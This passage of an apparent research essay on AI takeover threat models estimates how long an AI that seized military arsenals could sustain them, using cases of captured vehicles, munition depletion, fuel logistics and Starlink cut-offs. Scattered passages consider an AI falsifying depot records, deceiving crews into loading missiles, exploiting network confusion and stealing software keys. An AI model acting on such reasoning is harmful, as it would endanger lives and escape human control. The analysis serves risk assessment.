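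This estimate is only an illustration. It is too long because some contractors were still repairing Black Hawks in June and because parked aircraft also deteriorate. But the Taliban's own mechanics can repair some of what breaks and strip the rest for parts. Complex aircraft lost half their readiness within weeks in 2021, yet a much smaller force that flew less and had technicians who had changed sides was still flying four years later.

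#### Transport is easier than combat

A helicopter that can carry an injured person may be unable to fight. Transport requires sound engines, rotors, controls and basic instruments. Combat also requires working weapons, aiming equipment and radios, and a crew trained to use them together.

The Pentagon's 2022 account of what remained in Afghanistan suggests that the Taliban had little ability to carry out guided airstrikes. The aircraft that could drop guided weapons were either destroyed or out of order, and most of the 9,524 air-to-ground munitions the Taliban obtained were unguided. SIGAR mentioned an unconfirmed report of Taliban airstrikes on resistance fighters in the Panjshir valley. The Taliban have also flown Mi-17s over a military parade, but a flyover requires only a few aircraft to be working that day.

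The Taliban can manage with such a weak air force because they have few armed opponents at home. The UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) describes their rule as largely unchallenged, though they have clashed with Pakistan across the border. Their few dozen transport helicopters and light aircraft would be of little use against Pakistan's modern fighters. The Taliban's experience is therefore better evidence of how long an owner can keep some captured aircraft in use than of how long it could fight a war with them.

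### Captured vehicles in Afghanistan and Iraq

The Taliban captured far more ground vehicles than aircraft. The Pentagon estimated that over 40,000 American-supplied vehicles remained in Afghanistan, while a Taliban official claimed about 61,000, which may include vehicles from other countries. Taliban units have since patrolled in captured pickup trucks and armoured vehicles, and dozens of the armoured vehicles appeared in a parade.

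The Afghan army and police had also relied on contractors to maintain their vehicles. They reported doing only about 4 to 30 percent of the maintenance themselves, and the Pentagon had little confidence in those figures. The Taliban were able to use the vehicles despite poor support, at least at first, but how many still work is unknown.

A large captured fleet is easier to keep running because its owner can strip some of it for parts. The United States supplied nearly 24,000 Humvees to Afghan forces between 2005 and 2021. If only 10,000 of them survived, an owner who wanted to keep 2,000 running could strip four others for each one. At the same ratio, an owner of 33 Black Hawks could keep six or seven flying.

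Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, captured vehicles on a similar scale. Haider al-Abadi, then Iraq's prime minister, said in 2015 that the army had lost 2,300 Humvees when the group took Mosul. Islamic State drove some of them into battle and packed others with explosives for suicide attacks. A Humvee used as a bomb has to make only one trip, so it doesn't need long-term maintenance.

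The group had less success with complex weapons. It captured some American-made Abrams tanks from the Iraqi army, but there is little evidence that it used them much. It used Soviet-designed tanks captured in Syria far more. Maintenance was probably only part of the reason. Coalition aircraft were also hunting for captured armour, and an Abrams is easy to recognise.

Islamic State also had a chance to build a small air force. In October 2014 the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, reported that former Iraqi officers were training its members to fly three captured jets near Aleppo. The Syrian government said within days that it had destroyed two of them. The jets never played a noticeable part in the war because, although Islamic State had people who knew how to fly them, its enemy controlled the air and could attack the runway.

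### Tanks captured in Ukraine

Captured tanks have been much more useful in Ukraine. In October 2022 the British Ministry of Defence estimated that Ukraine had captured at least 440 Russian tanks and about 650 other armoured vehicles since the invasion began, and that captured tanks might make up over half of Ukraine's tanks in the field. Britain was supporting Ukraine and had reason to publicise Russian losses, but photographs of abandoned Russian equipment also suggested that Ukraine had captured many vehicles.

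Most of these tanks suited Ukraine because both armies had inherited Soviet designs. Ukraine already used versions of the T-72 and T-80, two of Russia's main tanks, and had crews, mechanics, repair plants and ammunition for them. A captured T-72 too badly damaged to fight could still supply parts for Ukraine's own T-72s.

Russia benefited in the same way. Its allies in eastern Ukraine had used the T-64, Ukraine's most common tank, since 2014, so they could put captured ones straight into service. Western tanks were harder to use. The German-designed Leopard 2 and the Abrams fire 120-millimetre ammunition, whereas Russian tanks fire 125-millimetre, and Russia had no ready supply of parts for either Western tank. Russia could not easily have equipped a battalion with them, but they were valuable for study and as trophies, and it displayed both types in Moscow in May 2024.

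A tank captured by the Russian or Ukrainian army joins a force that already has fuel, factories and trained people. The usefulness of captured tanks in Ukraine is therefore evidence about owners with the right supply system, and neither army is a good model of an owner without one. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be capturing more weapons of a type whose maintainers it already controlled.

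### Why simple and familiar machines last longer

A simple machine usually has fewer parts that can stop it working, and a mechanic can often find the fault by looking and listening. A pickup truck may share its parts with thousands of civilian vehicles, so an ordinary garage can repair it. The Black Hawk needs specialised parts and tools, and only trained people with test equipment can trace some of its electronic faults.

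A breakdown is also more serious in a helicopter than in a truck. If a truck's engine fails, someone can tow it home and fix it, but an engine failure in flight may destroy a helicopter and kill its crew, including one of very few pilots. A careful owner will therefore ground a helicopter for a fault that a truck driver would ignore.

Mechanics' familiarity with a machine can matter as much as its simplicity. In 2017, the training command estimated that Afghans would be able to do all the maintenance on their Mi-17s by 2019. But the Pentagon was replacing the Mi-17 with the Black Hawk, which pushed the expected date of self-sufficiency back to at least 2030. The Black Hawk is more complex, but much of the delay came from Afghan mechanics having to learn an unfamiliar helicopter. The leaders of the Special Mission Wing, a separate unit that flew special forces, expected its mechanics to need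 about six years to switch from the Mi-17 to the Black Hawk.

But even mechanics who know an aircraft well need a depot for major overhauls. Afghan mechanics could do nearly all the routine work on the Mi-17, while major overhauls took place abroad. In June 2021, 24 of Afghanistan's 56 Mi-17s were in long-term maintenance or otherwise unavailable, a larger share than for the Black Hawk. Heavy flying had also worn the fleet down. When the government fell, ten Mi-17s were at plants in Ukraine, Bulgaria and Slovakia.

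Familiarity with an aircraft does not guarantee a supply of parts either. The United States turned away from the Mi-17 partly because Russian parts had become hard to get after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The Taliban may find them easier to obtain, since Russia has become the only country to recognise their government. If so, their Mi-17s could keep flying after the Black Hawks captured on the same day have been stripped for parts.

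## Ammunition and fuel use in recent wars

The Taliban's captured helicopters have lasted partly because the Taliban seldom fight with them. A force in heavy combat also has to replace the ammunition it fires and the fuel it burns, which is hard even for a large state whose factories are still working.

### Shells, drones and missiles in Ukraine

Oleksandr Syrskyi, a former commander of Ukraine's armed forces, said in November 2026 that Russian artillery was firing about 12,000 medium and heavy shells a day. HeadTopics' *Ehemaliger Befehlshaber der ukrainischen Streitkräfte* also gives his daily figures for drones designed to crash into their targets: roughly 10,000 that were apparently small and steered by a pilot using video, and 1,000 others.

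The Ukrainian General Staff's count for a single day is similar. UA.News' *Over the past 24 hours, 135 battles took place on the front* (2026) lists 9,018 attack drones, 262 guided bombs and 2,284 shelling attacks. If Syrskyi's shell figure is right, the average shelling attack uses about five shells. Both sets of figures come from the Ukrainian military, which needs foreign aid and has a reason to stress the scale of the attacks.

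At Syrskyi's rates, Russia uses about 360,000 shells and 330,000 drones a month. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 250,000 shells a month. Its output may have grown since then, and it has also relied on old Soviet stocks and deliveries from North Korea. In about a month, Russia would use as many drones as the some 340,000 small ones that the United States plans to field by the end of 2027, according to Dilts (2026), in *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*

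Long-range missiles are much scarcer. Terajima (2026), in *Russia has capacity to produce over 200 ballistic, cruise missiles per month*, reported that Ukraine's military intelligence service estimates Russia can make more than 200 ballistic and cruise missiles a month, or about seven a day. Up to 110 of the monthly total are ballistic. Russia can save missiles for a few weeks and fire them in a large salvo, but once its old stock is gone, it cannot fire more on average than it makes or imports.

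### Interceptors and strike missiles used against Iran

American missile stocks are secret, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimates them from public documents. Its figures cover the missiles US forces fired at Iran and the interceptors they fired at Iranian missiles.

During the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, US forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s to help defend Israel, according to CSIS estimates in Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026). Both shoot down ballistic missiles at very high altitude, THAAD from trucks and the SM-3 from warships. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said that at this rate the United States would use half its interceptors in four to five weeks.

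Her estimate roughly matches CSIS's figures. CSIS counted 534 THAAD interceptors and 414 SM-3s, or 948 in total. Firing 180 to 230 in 12 days uses 15 to 19 a day, so half of the 948 would last 25 to 32 days.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the first campaign lasted 39 days. The International Institute for Strategic Studies later used CSIS's estimates of what US forces had fired (*Media Monitor*, 2026). The table combines those estimates with figures from CSIS's *Last Rounds?* and replacement dates from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The Patriot is a shorter-range interceptor than THAAD, the Tomahawk is a ship-launched cruise missile, and the JASSM is an air-launched one.

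| Munition | US use in 39 days | Share of pre-war stock | Recent yearly output | Return to pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% | About 650, half for allies | After May 2029 |
| THAAD | 190–290 | 53–81% | 96 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Over 1,000 | About a third | Under 200 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | About 1,100 | About a third | Nearly 500 | Within about a year |

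JASSM stocks recover quickly because the Air Force had been ordering hundreds of the missiles every year. The Navy had bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* puts current deliveries at roughly 15 Tomahawks a month. US forces therefore fired about seven weeks' worth of Tomahawk deliveries on an average day of the campaign.

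More money can't fix the shortage quickly. The US Army awarded a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots in July 2026, but CSIS analyst Mark Cancian said a missile takes three or four years to arrive after the government pays for it, and sometimes five. "What we're getting now are missiles that were funded in 2023," he told the BBC, as quoted by Army Times (2026). The war also did not cause all of the shortage. The Army's top general had warned two months before it began that stocks of both interceptors would stay low until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

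The replacement dates in the table assume that the fighting had ended. But it resumed in July, and by 3 November the United States had used between a third and two-thirds of its key munitions, according to a CSIS update described in Interfax's *Пентагон израсходовал запасы критически важных ракет большой дальности*.

### From stocks to days of supply

CSIS estimates Patriot use at 1,060 to 1,430 missiles in 39 days, or 27 to 37 a day. The pre-war stock of about 2,330 would have lasted 86 days at the lower rate and 63 at the higher one. By the ceasefire 900 to 1,270 were left, enough for another 24 to 47 days at those rates. In late July CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 remained, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), which would last 21 to 31 days.

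The war began much more intensely than these averages suggest. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, or about 125 a day. If US forces had fired two Patriots at each one, they would have used 250 a day and exhausted the pre-war stock in nine days. But other countries also fired interceptors, and after a week Iran's ballistic missile launches had fallen by 90 percent.

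Forces also change what they fire as stocks run down. Once US forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, they switched from the JASSM, which costs $2.6 million, to guided bombs that cost under $100,000 and carry the same 1,000-pound explosive payload. Because of this switch, CSIS could conclude that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the war with Iran, though it warned about a war with China.

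Substituting guided bombs for long-range missiles would be less useful to an AI. A guided bomb has a short range, so an aircraft has to carry it close to the target, and CSIS noted that using such bombs extensively requires control of the air. The November update found that most munitions left in American arsenals had a range under 450 kilometres. A force that has fired its long-range missiles therefore relies more on its aircraft, which need mechanics, and has to risk them more often.

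There are no cheap substitutes for interceptors against ballistic missiles. Park wrote in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Navy ships with suitable missiles were generally too far away to help, and that low stocks might force the United States to take more risks with interceptions. This could mean firing fewer interceptors at each incoming missile or letting some missiles through.

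### How secrecy widens the range

To estimate how many missiles are left, CSIS uses Pentagon budget documents to count those delivered over the past 20 years, which it assumes is their shelf life. It deducts 5 percent for training and testing, then subtracts reported or estimated use in earlier campaigns. An error at any step affects the final estimate.

THAAD is a good example because the stock is small. CSIS's first estimates for the 2026 campaign imply about six interceptors a day. Holding that rate fixed shows how much the answer depends on the estimate of the stock:

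| Source of estimate | Pre-war stock | Interceptors left | Days of supply at six a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April 2026 | About 360 | 70–170 | 12–28 |
| CSIS, July 2026 | 452 | 234–278 | 39–46 |
| CNN's sources, August 2026 | 452, using CSIS's figure | About 90 | 15 |

The estimated number of interceptors left was higher in July than in April, even though fighting had resumed. New production can't explain most of the rise, since the factory makes only 96 a year. CSIS had raised its estimate of the pre-war stock, and later budget documents showed that some interceptors had arrived earlier than planned. The figure of 534 from December 2025 may be the total delivered. Subtracting 5 percent and the roughly 150 fired in the Twelve-Day War leaves 357, almost exactly the April figure.

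*US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites unnamed sources who told CNN that nearly four-fifths of the pre-war THAAD stock was gone. The sources said they knew the contents of an internal inventory report. If they did, they may have had better information than CSIS, but people who leak such figures often want to influence a decision. The Pentagon replied that the military had everything it needed and gave no count.

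The same uncertainty could make an AI's threats with seized missiles more credible. But the missiles' former owner would have records of what was in each depot, so the AI would need to have altered or destroyed those records beforehand. Even then, people who had worked at the depot might remember roughly what was there.

### One-way weapons and reusable launchers

A missile or one-way attack drone is used once, but its launcher is usually reusable and needs upkeep and a crew. A seized arsenal can therefore become useless because the missiles run out, or because there is no working launcher or crew to fire those that are left.

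A THAAD battery has six truck-mounted launchers with eight interceptors each, one radar and about 90 soldiers. Without the radar, the battery can't aim its 48 interceptors, even if they are in perfect condition. A replacement would be hard to find, because the manufacturer had delivered only 13 of these radars to the United States when CSIS wrote.

Guns also wear out, because each shell erodes the barrel. Russian shelling attacks fell from 2,600 to 1,900 in November 2026, according to Interia's *Rosja ma problem z lufami?* (2026). These are probably daily figures, since the General Staff counted 2,284 on one day that month. Yevhen Dykyi, a Ukrainian veteran, thought Russia might be running short of barrels rather than shells. He said Russian industry had been able to replace at most 10 percent of the artillery's worn-out barrels a few years earlier.

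If a barrel lasted 2,000 shells, a figure invented for illustration, firing 12,000 shells a day would wear out six barrels a day, or 180 a month. But Dykyi also offered another explanation, that North Korea might be sending less ammunition. Ukrainian intelligence had just reported that North Korea had stopped its deliveries, so worn barrels may not be the main cause.

Iran's launches in 2026 may be a clearer case of launchers running short before missiles. Military Times reported that Iran had roughly 2,500 missiles when the war began. Iran had about 200 launchers at the end of the 2025 war, though it may have added more. It fired about 500 missiles in four days, which should have left most of the stock, but its rate of fire then collapsed. American and Israeli strikes had probably destroyed launchers, buried missiles in tunnels or made crews afraid to come out. Iran may also have held missiles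 back on purpose.

### One large attack

An AI that seized an arsenal could carry out one large attack even if it could never prepare another. The size of that attack would depend mostly on how many weapons were already in launchers. A US destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks, and a guided-missile submarine can carry up to 154. One fully loaded submarine and five destroyers with 30 each could fire all 304 of their Tomahawks within hours. At the average rate of the 2026 campaign, that many would last nearly 12 days.

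After that the ships would have to go into port, because crews can't yet reload these missiles at sea. The port would have to be willing to load them and have Tomahawks in stock. CSIS thought the 1,000 Tomahawks fired at Iran might have been nearly all of those available in the region, although the United States still had about twice as many elsewhere.

According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, munitions go into a bunker after production and come out only for a war or when they expire. Missiles stored this way are less useful for a sudden attack because somebody has to open the bunker, move each missile and load it. An AI that had deceived the crews might get them to do this, but one that had captured only the bunker couldn't fire the missiles.

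Cheap attack drones might be easier to use in large numbers. The American LUCAS, copied from an Iranian design, costs about $35,000 and can fly roughly 500 miles. Its warhead weighs only 40 pounds, so 25 of them would carry about as much as one JASSM, for a third of the price. People still have to set up the drones for launch. The small video-guided drones common in Ukraine reach only about 20 miles, so they are dangerous near a captured depot but can't reach a distant capital.

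Iran's large first attack used 500 missiles and more than 2,000 drones in four days. Some missiles got through the defences and caused casualties, but the bombing of Iran continued for another five weeks.

Iran's remaining weapons still gave it leverage. Cohen and colleagues reported that President Trump cancelled planned strikes in August after Gulf governments told him they feared Iranian retaliation against their energy plants. Warnings about low American munitions stocks also helped persuade some of his advisers against the strikes. Iran had lost most of its ability to launch large salvoes, but its opponents were short of interceptors, so even a small salvo was a serious threat. An AI might have similar leverage if it struck after a war had emptied its opponents' stocks. But Iran also had a government, factories and surviving military units to back its threat, and an AI with a captured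 arsenal might not.

### Fuel at Kyiv and in the Ardennes

Tanks, trucks and aircraft need more fuel every day or so, and two offensives show what can happen when it does not arrive.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, part of its army drove south from Belarus towards Kyiv. Within days, satellite images showed military vehicles along some 40 miles of road northwest of the city. The column barely moved for more than a week. By about 10 March, many of the vehicles had dispersed into nearby towns and woods. Russia completed its withdrawal from the Kyiv region in early April.

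American officials said that the Russian column advancing on Kyiv was short of fuel and food. Russia is one of the world's largest oil producers and the border was within about 100 miles, so the difficulty was getting fuel to the vehicles. Supply trucks had to use the same crowded roads as the tanks, and mud made it hard to drive around them. The Russians also seem to have expected to take Kyiv in a few days and brought only enough supplies for that.

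Fuel was only one of the column's problems. Ukrainian troops also ambushed it, destroyed bridges and flooded land north of Kyiv. The stalled force was still dangerous. Russian artillery near Kyiv continued firing for weeks, and Ukraine had to keep troops there to contain it.

Germany's attack in the Ardennes in December 1944 depended partly on capturing fuel. Its armies were to break through American lines in Belgium and Luxembourg, cross the Meuse and reach the port of Antwerp. Germany had saved up fuel for the attack, but much of it was still far behind the front when the tanks set off, and commanders hoped to take more from the Americans.

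One spearhead, under the SS officer Joachim Peiper, captured about 50,000 gallons of fuel at the village of Büllingen on the second day of the offensive and made American prisoners fill its vehicles. The next day it passed close to an American dump near Stavelot that held around a million gallons, but did not take it. Soldiers guarding the dump burned part of the fuel to block the road, and the Americans removed most of the rest.

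American troops then cut Peiper's force off. German aircraft tried to drop fuel to it by parachute, but most of the fuel landed among the Americans. A week after capturing the fuel at Büllingen, Peiper and about 800 men escaped on foot, leaving their tanks behind. Another German division ran short of fuel a few miles from the Meuse, and American armour destroyed much of the division there.

### Taking supplies by force

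The German plan is a useful test of the reply that an AI could capture what it needed. If a force has a stock *S*, uses *u* a day and captures *c* a day, the stock lasts *S* / (*u* − *c*) days. The captured drone base in the earlier example had 60,000 gallons of fuel and used 6,000 a day, so it could operate for ten days. If raids brought in 4,000 gallons a day beyond what the raids themselves used, it could operate for 30 days. To continue indefinitely, it would have to capture 6,000 gallons every day, going further each time as it emptied the nearest dumps.

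An AI that seized weapons would first have to find the right supplies. Peiper missed the largest fuel dump in his area, but an AI with access to military supply records might know the location of every depot. Fuel is also fairly interchangeable. Civilian airports store jet fuel, and many military vehicles can run on ordinary diesel. Missiles, however, have to match their launchers, so a Patriot battery can't fire a captured THAAD interceptor.

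A small force can manage to move its fuel. The drone base's 6,000 gallons a day is just over one load for a 5,000-gallon tanker lorry. A hundred tanks burning 300 gallons each a day would need 30,000 gallons, or six loads. Six lorries would be enough if each round trip took a day, but three-day trips would require 18, plus drivers and fuel for the lorries themselves. Missiles also need cranes or other lifting equipment and trained handlers, unless robots could do the work.

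Protecting captured supplies may be the hardest part. Their former owner can burn them before leaving, as the Americans did with part of the fuel near Stavelot, or bomb them later, because it knows where the depots are. Spreading the supplies over many sites makes them harder to destroy, but each site needs guards and transport. An AI would also have to defend the roads, and the interceptors protecting its fuel from air attack would run out too.

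A small drone force could fly for weeks or months on fuel from a depot captured intact and unnoticed. Captured missiles would run out as they were fired, and to replace them the AI would need a factory, its suppliers and their workers. The factory might finish some partly built missiles within months, but a newly ordered batch of THAAD interceptors takes almost four and a half years to complete.

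## Satellite links, positioning and software support

An AI with plenty of fuel and missiles still has to get its orders to the weapons. A remotely operated weapon depends on a steady supply of information, which can fail even when the machine is in perfect condition.

### What a weapon loses first

Operators lose live control of a drone as soon as its data link fails. A Reaper's crew, for example, can no longer steer it, fire its missiles or see through its camera. Satellite antennas on sea drones help operators guide the craft and classify targets by video, as Sidharth Kaushal explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). Large drones usually have a preset route to follow if the link drops, so the crew can regain control if the link returns before the fuel runs out.

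The other losses take longer to matter. Without GPS, a weapon has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it travels. Threat data, which lets an aircraft's computer recognise enemy radars and avoid them, loses value as the enemy changes its equipment. The times below are rough estimates.

| What stops | When it starts to matter | What the weapon can still do |
|---|---|---|
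| Live control | Seconds | Follow a preset route, hit stored coordinates |
| Target updates | Minutes for a truck, years for a power station | Attack things that don't move |
| Satellite positioning | Under a minute for a cheap drone, up to hours for an aircraft | Navigate with growing error |
| New codes | When the current ones expire | Fly without encrypted links |
| Threat data and software fixes | Months | Fly and fire, with more risk of being shot down |

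### Losing the link in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for much of its communication and drone video. At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025 Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the whole front. It was working again by about 1:05 a.m., according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Brovdi said that during the outage crews flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core of the network, according to NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025). The outage was short and hit users around the world, so it is weak evidence of how one army would cope if somebody cut off its link for weeks.

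#### Unregistered Russian terminals, February 2026

Russian forces had also been using Starlink, with terminals they bought through third countries and activated in other people's names. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) describes how Ukraine and SpaceX stopped them. By 31 January 2026, terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour no longer got a signal, which ruled out most uses on attack drones. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister announced a whitelist of approved terminals, and no others would work in Ukraine. SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026).

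Russia launched 7,887 small video-guided attack drones on 4 February and 4,130 the next day, according to Antena 3's *„Catastrofa” Starlink pentru armata rusă în Ucraina*. Two days of figures are weak evidence, and Ukrainian soldiers doubted that the attacks had become much rarer. By November, Ukraine's General Staff was counting more than 9,000 attack drones in a day.

The change on the ground is also hard to interpret. Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest advance since June 2023, according to an AFP analysis in BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026). But Ukraine and military analysts thought Russia had controlled only 72 of those square kilometres and had merely claimed the other 129. Russia's gains fell from 141 square kilometres in the last week of January to 74 in the week of 8 February, although NV's *Ukraine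 pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted* (2026) notes that they had fluctuated a lot since November. Russia's defence ministry said the cut-off had made no difference to its drone forces, a claim that outraged pro-Russian war bloggers, according to blue News (2026).

Russian units went back to older equipment. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* said Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. OSW estimated that Russian forces relied mainly on traditional communications for several days. On 9 February an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own internet terminals to the front. Russia's planned equivalent of Starlink was much further off, with 16 satellites built and none in orbit. The cut-off probably made Russian forces slower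 and easier to overhear, but they could still fight.

Ukraine used a whitelist, and the process took about a week. Most Ukrainian users had registered in time and kept their connection. A whitelist might also let commanders shut an AI out of a shared system without cutting off their loyal bases. But it only works if its owner knows which terminals are friendly, and any terminal an AI captured at a loyal base would already be on the list.

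#### Speed limits, October 2026

Eight months later, on the morning of 14 October, Ukraine's own drones began losing their Starshield connection above 160 kilometres an hour, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). SpaceX provides Starshield, the military version of Starlink, mainly under contracts with the Pentagon. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a day later it rose again. A drone attacking a target 100 kilometres away needs about 38 minutes at 160 kilometres an hour and 86 minutes at 70, so the lower limit gave Russian gunners more than twice as long to shoot at it.

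*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reported that hits on Russian equipment recorded by Oko Gora, a project that works from open sources, were 71 percent below the previous month's average on the first day. If Oko Gora relies on video from the drones, a bad link would reduce both the number of hits and the project's ability to record them. One commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

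Air defence suffered much less. Ukraine shot down about 74 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones between 14 and 24 October, down from 77 percent before, according to Institute for the Study of War figures in Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026). About 26 in every 100 therefore got through instead of 23, an increase of about 13 percent. The 74 percent figure is an average for the whole period, including days when the limit was looser. Ukraine could also use F-16s with air-to-air missiles, at greater cost and risk.

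Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the links were working at over 400 kilometres an hour (The Indian Express, *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability*, 2026). The speed limits returned in November, and President Zelensky said interceptor drones were again losing contact above 161 kilometres an hour along the front and over occupied territory (Associated Press, *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter*, 2026). By 27 November the limits applied only over Russian-occupied land, where they still hampered mid-range strikes (Myronyshena, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026).

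Nobody has established publicly who ordered the October limits. According to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, unnamed officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, but a senior US official denied that the president had asked for it. Musk first said that such decisions belonged to the military or the president, and reports conflict on whether he later admitted ordering the restriction himself. In November Zelensky was still asking whether the problem was technical. An AI with access to a network's settings could benefit from similar confusion, because its victims might spend days working out whether they faced a fault, a policy or an attack.

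### A week without American intelligence

An army can lose target updates even when its links and weapons still work. The United States restricted intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 5 March 2025 and resumed it after talks on 11 March, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*.

Reports conflict on what the pause covered. Defense One's *Even a brief pause in the flow of US arms and intel* (2025) cites a source who said it applied only to intelligence collected over Russian territory, but another journalist reported that Ukraine had also lost targeting data for HIMARS, an American long-range rocket launcher. On 3 March, two days before the pause officially began, one Ukrainian officer quoted by the Daily Herald received his last American coordinate for a long-range drone strike.

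At the time, Ukraine was losing ground in Kursk, the Russian region it had invaded the previous August. Soldiers there called the lack of American intelligence "especially problematic", according to Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’* (2025). By 12 March Russia had retaken just over 70 percent of the 514 square miles Ukraine had once held. But an analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk* (2025) warned that "correlation is not causation", and Russia had retaken much of that land before the pause.

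The rocket launchers could still fire throughout, but without fresh coordinates their crews had fewer moving or hidden targets worth firing at. This loss would have little effect on an AI that wanted to threaten cities or power stations, whose positions are public and fixed. It would matter much more if the AI had to defend a base against troops and launchers that kept moving.

### Whether the United States could switch off exported F-35s

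The pause in aid to Ukraine made other American allies worry about their own weapons. In March 2025 media across Europe asked whether the F-35 had a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable it remotely. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible, and Switzerland's defence department said nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*.

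These statements come from a seller and its customers, who would all be embarrassed by a kill switch, but no evidence of one has emerged. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argued that Washington could get the same result more slowly by ending its support. That support includes spare parts and an American-run computer network that nearly all foreign operators rely on for maintenance records and mission planning.

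F-35s also rely on mission data files, which help pilots recognise and counter threats. Specialists at a US Air Force complex write and test these files for most partners. British, Australian, Italian and Norwegian personnel work there with Americans, and Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes how the Italian team completed a file on its own. But US policy forbids partners to run independent tests outside the continental United States, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*. An ally could therefore have people who know how to write the files but lose access to the US laboratory.

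How long an F-35 would remain useful after such a break is uncertain. Defense News (2016) quoted an official as saying that a squadron could store its data and operate for about 30 days without connecting to its national server. That figure comes from an older version of the network and refers to how long a squadron can store records, so the aircraft would not necessarily become unusable after 30 days.

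The American fleet's record casts doubt, at least for new software versions, on a stronger claim reported by Fortune (2025), that delayed updates could make a whole fleet inoperable. *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found that the fleet received no new combat capability in fiscal year 2025. One software version was still not in service more than 45 months after its first test flight, and pilots flew with older software in the meantime. New versions can also make things worse. Testers filed 17 reports of faults in that version, many of them in functions that had worked before. An owner who lost software support would still have a familiar version but could not get the capabilities it lacked.

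Some owners might try to change the software themselves. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said in February 2026 that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning remove the maker's restrictions. He gave no details, and The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) replied that the aircraft's cryptography sets strict limits. Israel negotiated in advance the right to operate its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own depot maintenance. The US Air Force still lists Israel among the countries that pay for its mission data work.

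An AI might be able to produce new threat data itself. When Ukraine received F-16s from European countries, American specialists took two weeks to understand an unfamiliar electronic warfare system, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *Dominate the spectrum*. They had data from Denmark and Norway and used a partner's laboratory for testing. An AI might work as fast with the same help. It would also need recent intelligence about enemy radars and any keys the aircraft requires to accept new files. An AI inside the manufacturer's computers might obtain those keys, but one that held only captured aircraft would have to break the encryption.

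### Weapons that need fewer links

Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption* notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, so radio jamming has no effect, and a pilot who steers by camera doesn't need GPS. But the cable adds weight and can snag or break, and the operator needs equipment at the other end, usually within a few tens of kilometres.

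Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Sensors measure each acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up to work out where the weapon has gone, so small errors add up too. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant *b*, the position is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.1 metres per second squared, a figure chosen to represent a cheap sensor, a drone is 5 metres off after ten seconds, 180 metres after a minute and 18 kilometres after ten minutes. The much better systems in military aircraft typically drift by about a mile an hour.

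A weapon with a short flight can therefore work well without GPS. According to the US Air Force, half of JDAM guided bombs will land within 5 metres of the target with GPS. Without it, half will land within 30 metres, for falls of up to 100 seconds, provided the aircraft knew its own position when it released the bomb. That is accurate enough to damage a large building, but often not to hit a tank.

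On longer flights the weapon has to correct its drift by checking its position against the ground. Early Tomahawks did this by comparing the height of the land below with a stored map and, near the target, camera images with stored pictures. Modern drones can do something similar with a small camera and computer. The method works badly over the sea and flat desert, which offer few landmarks, and it needs maps made in advance.

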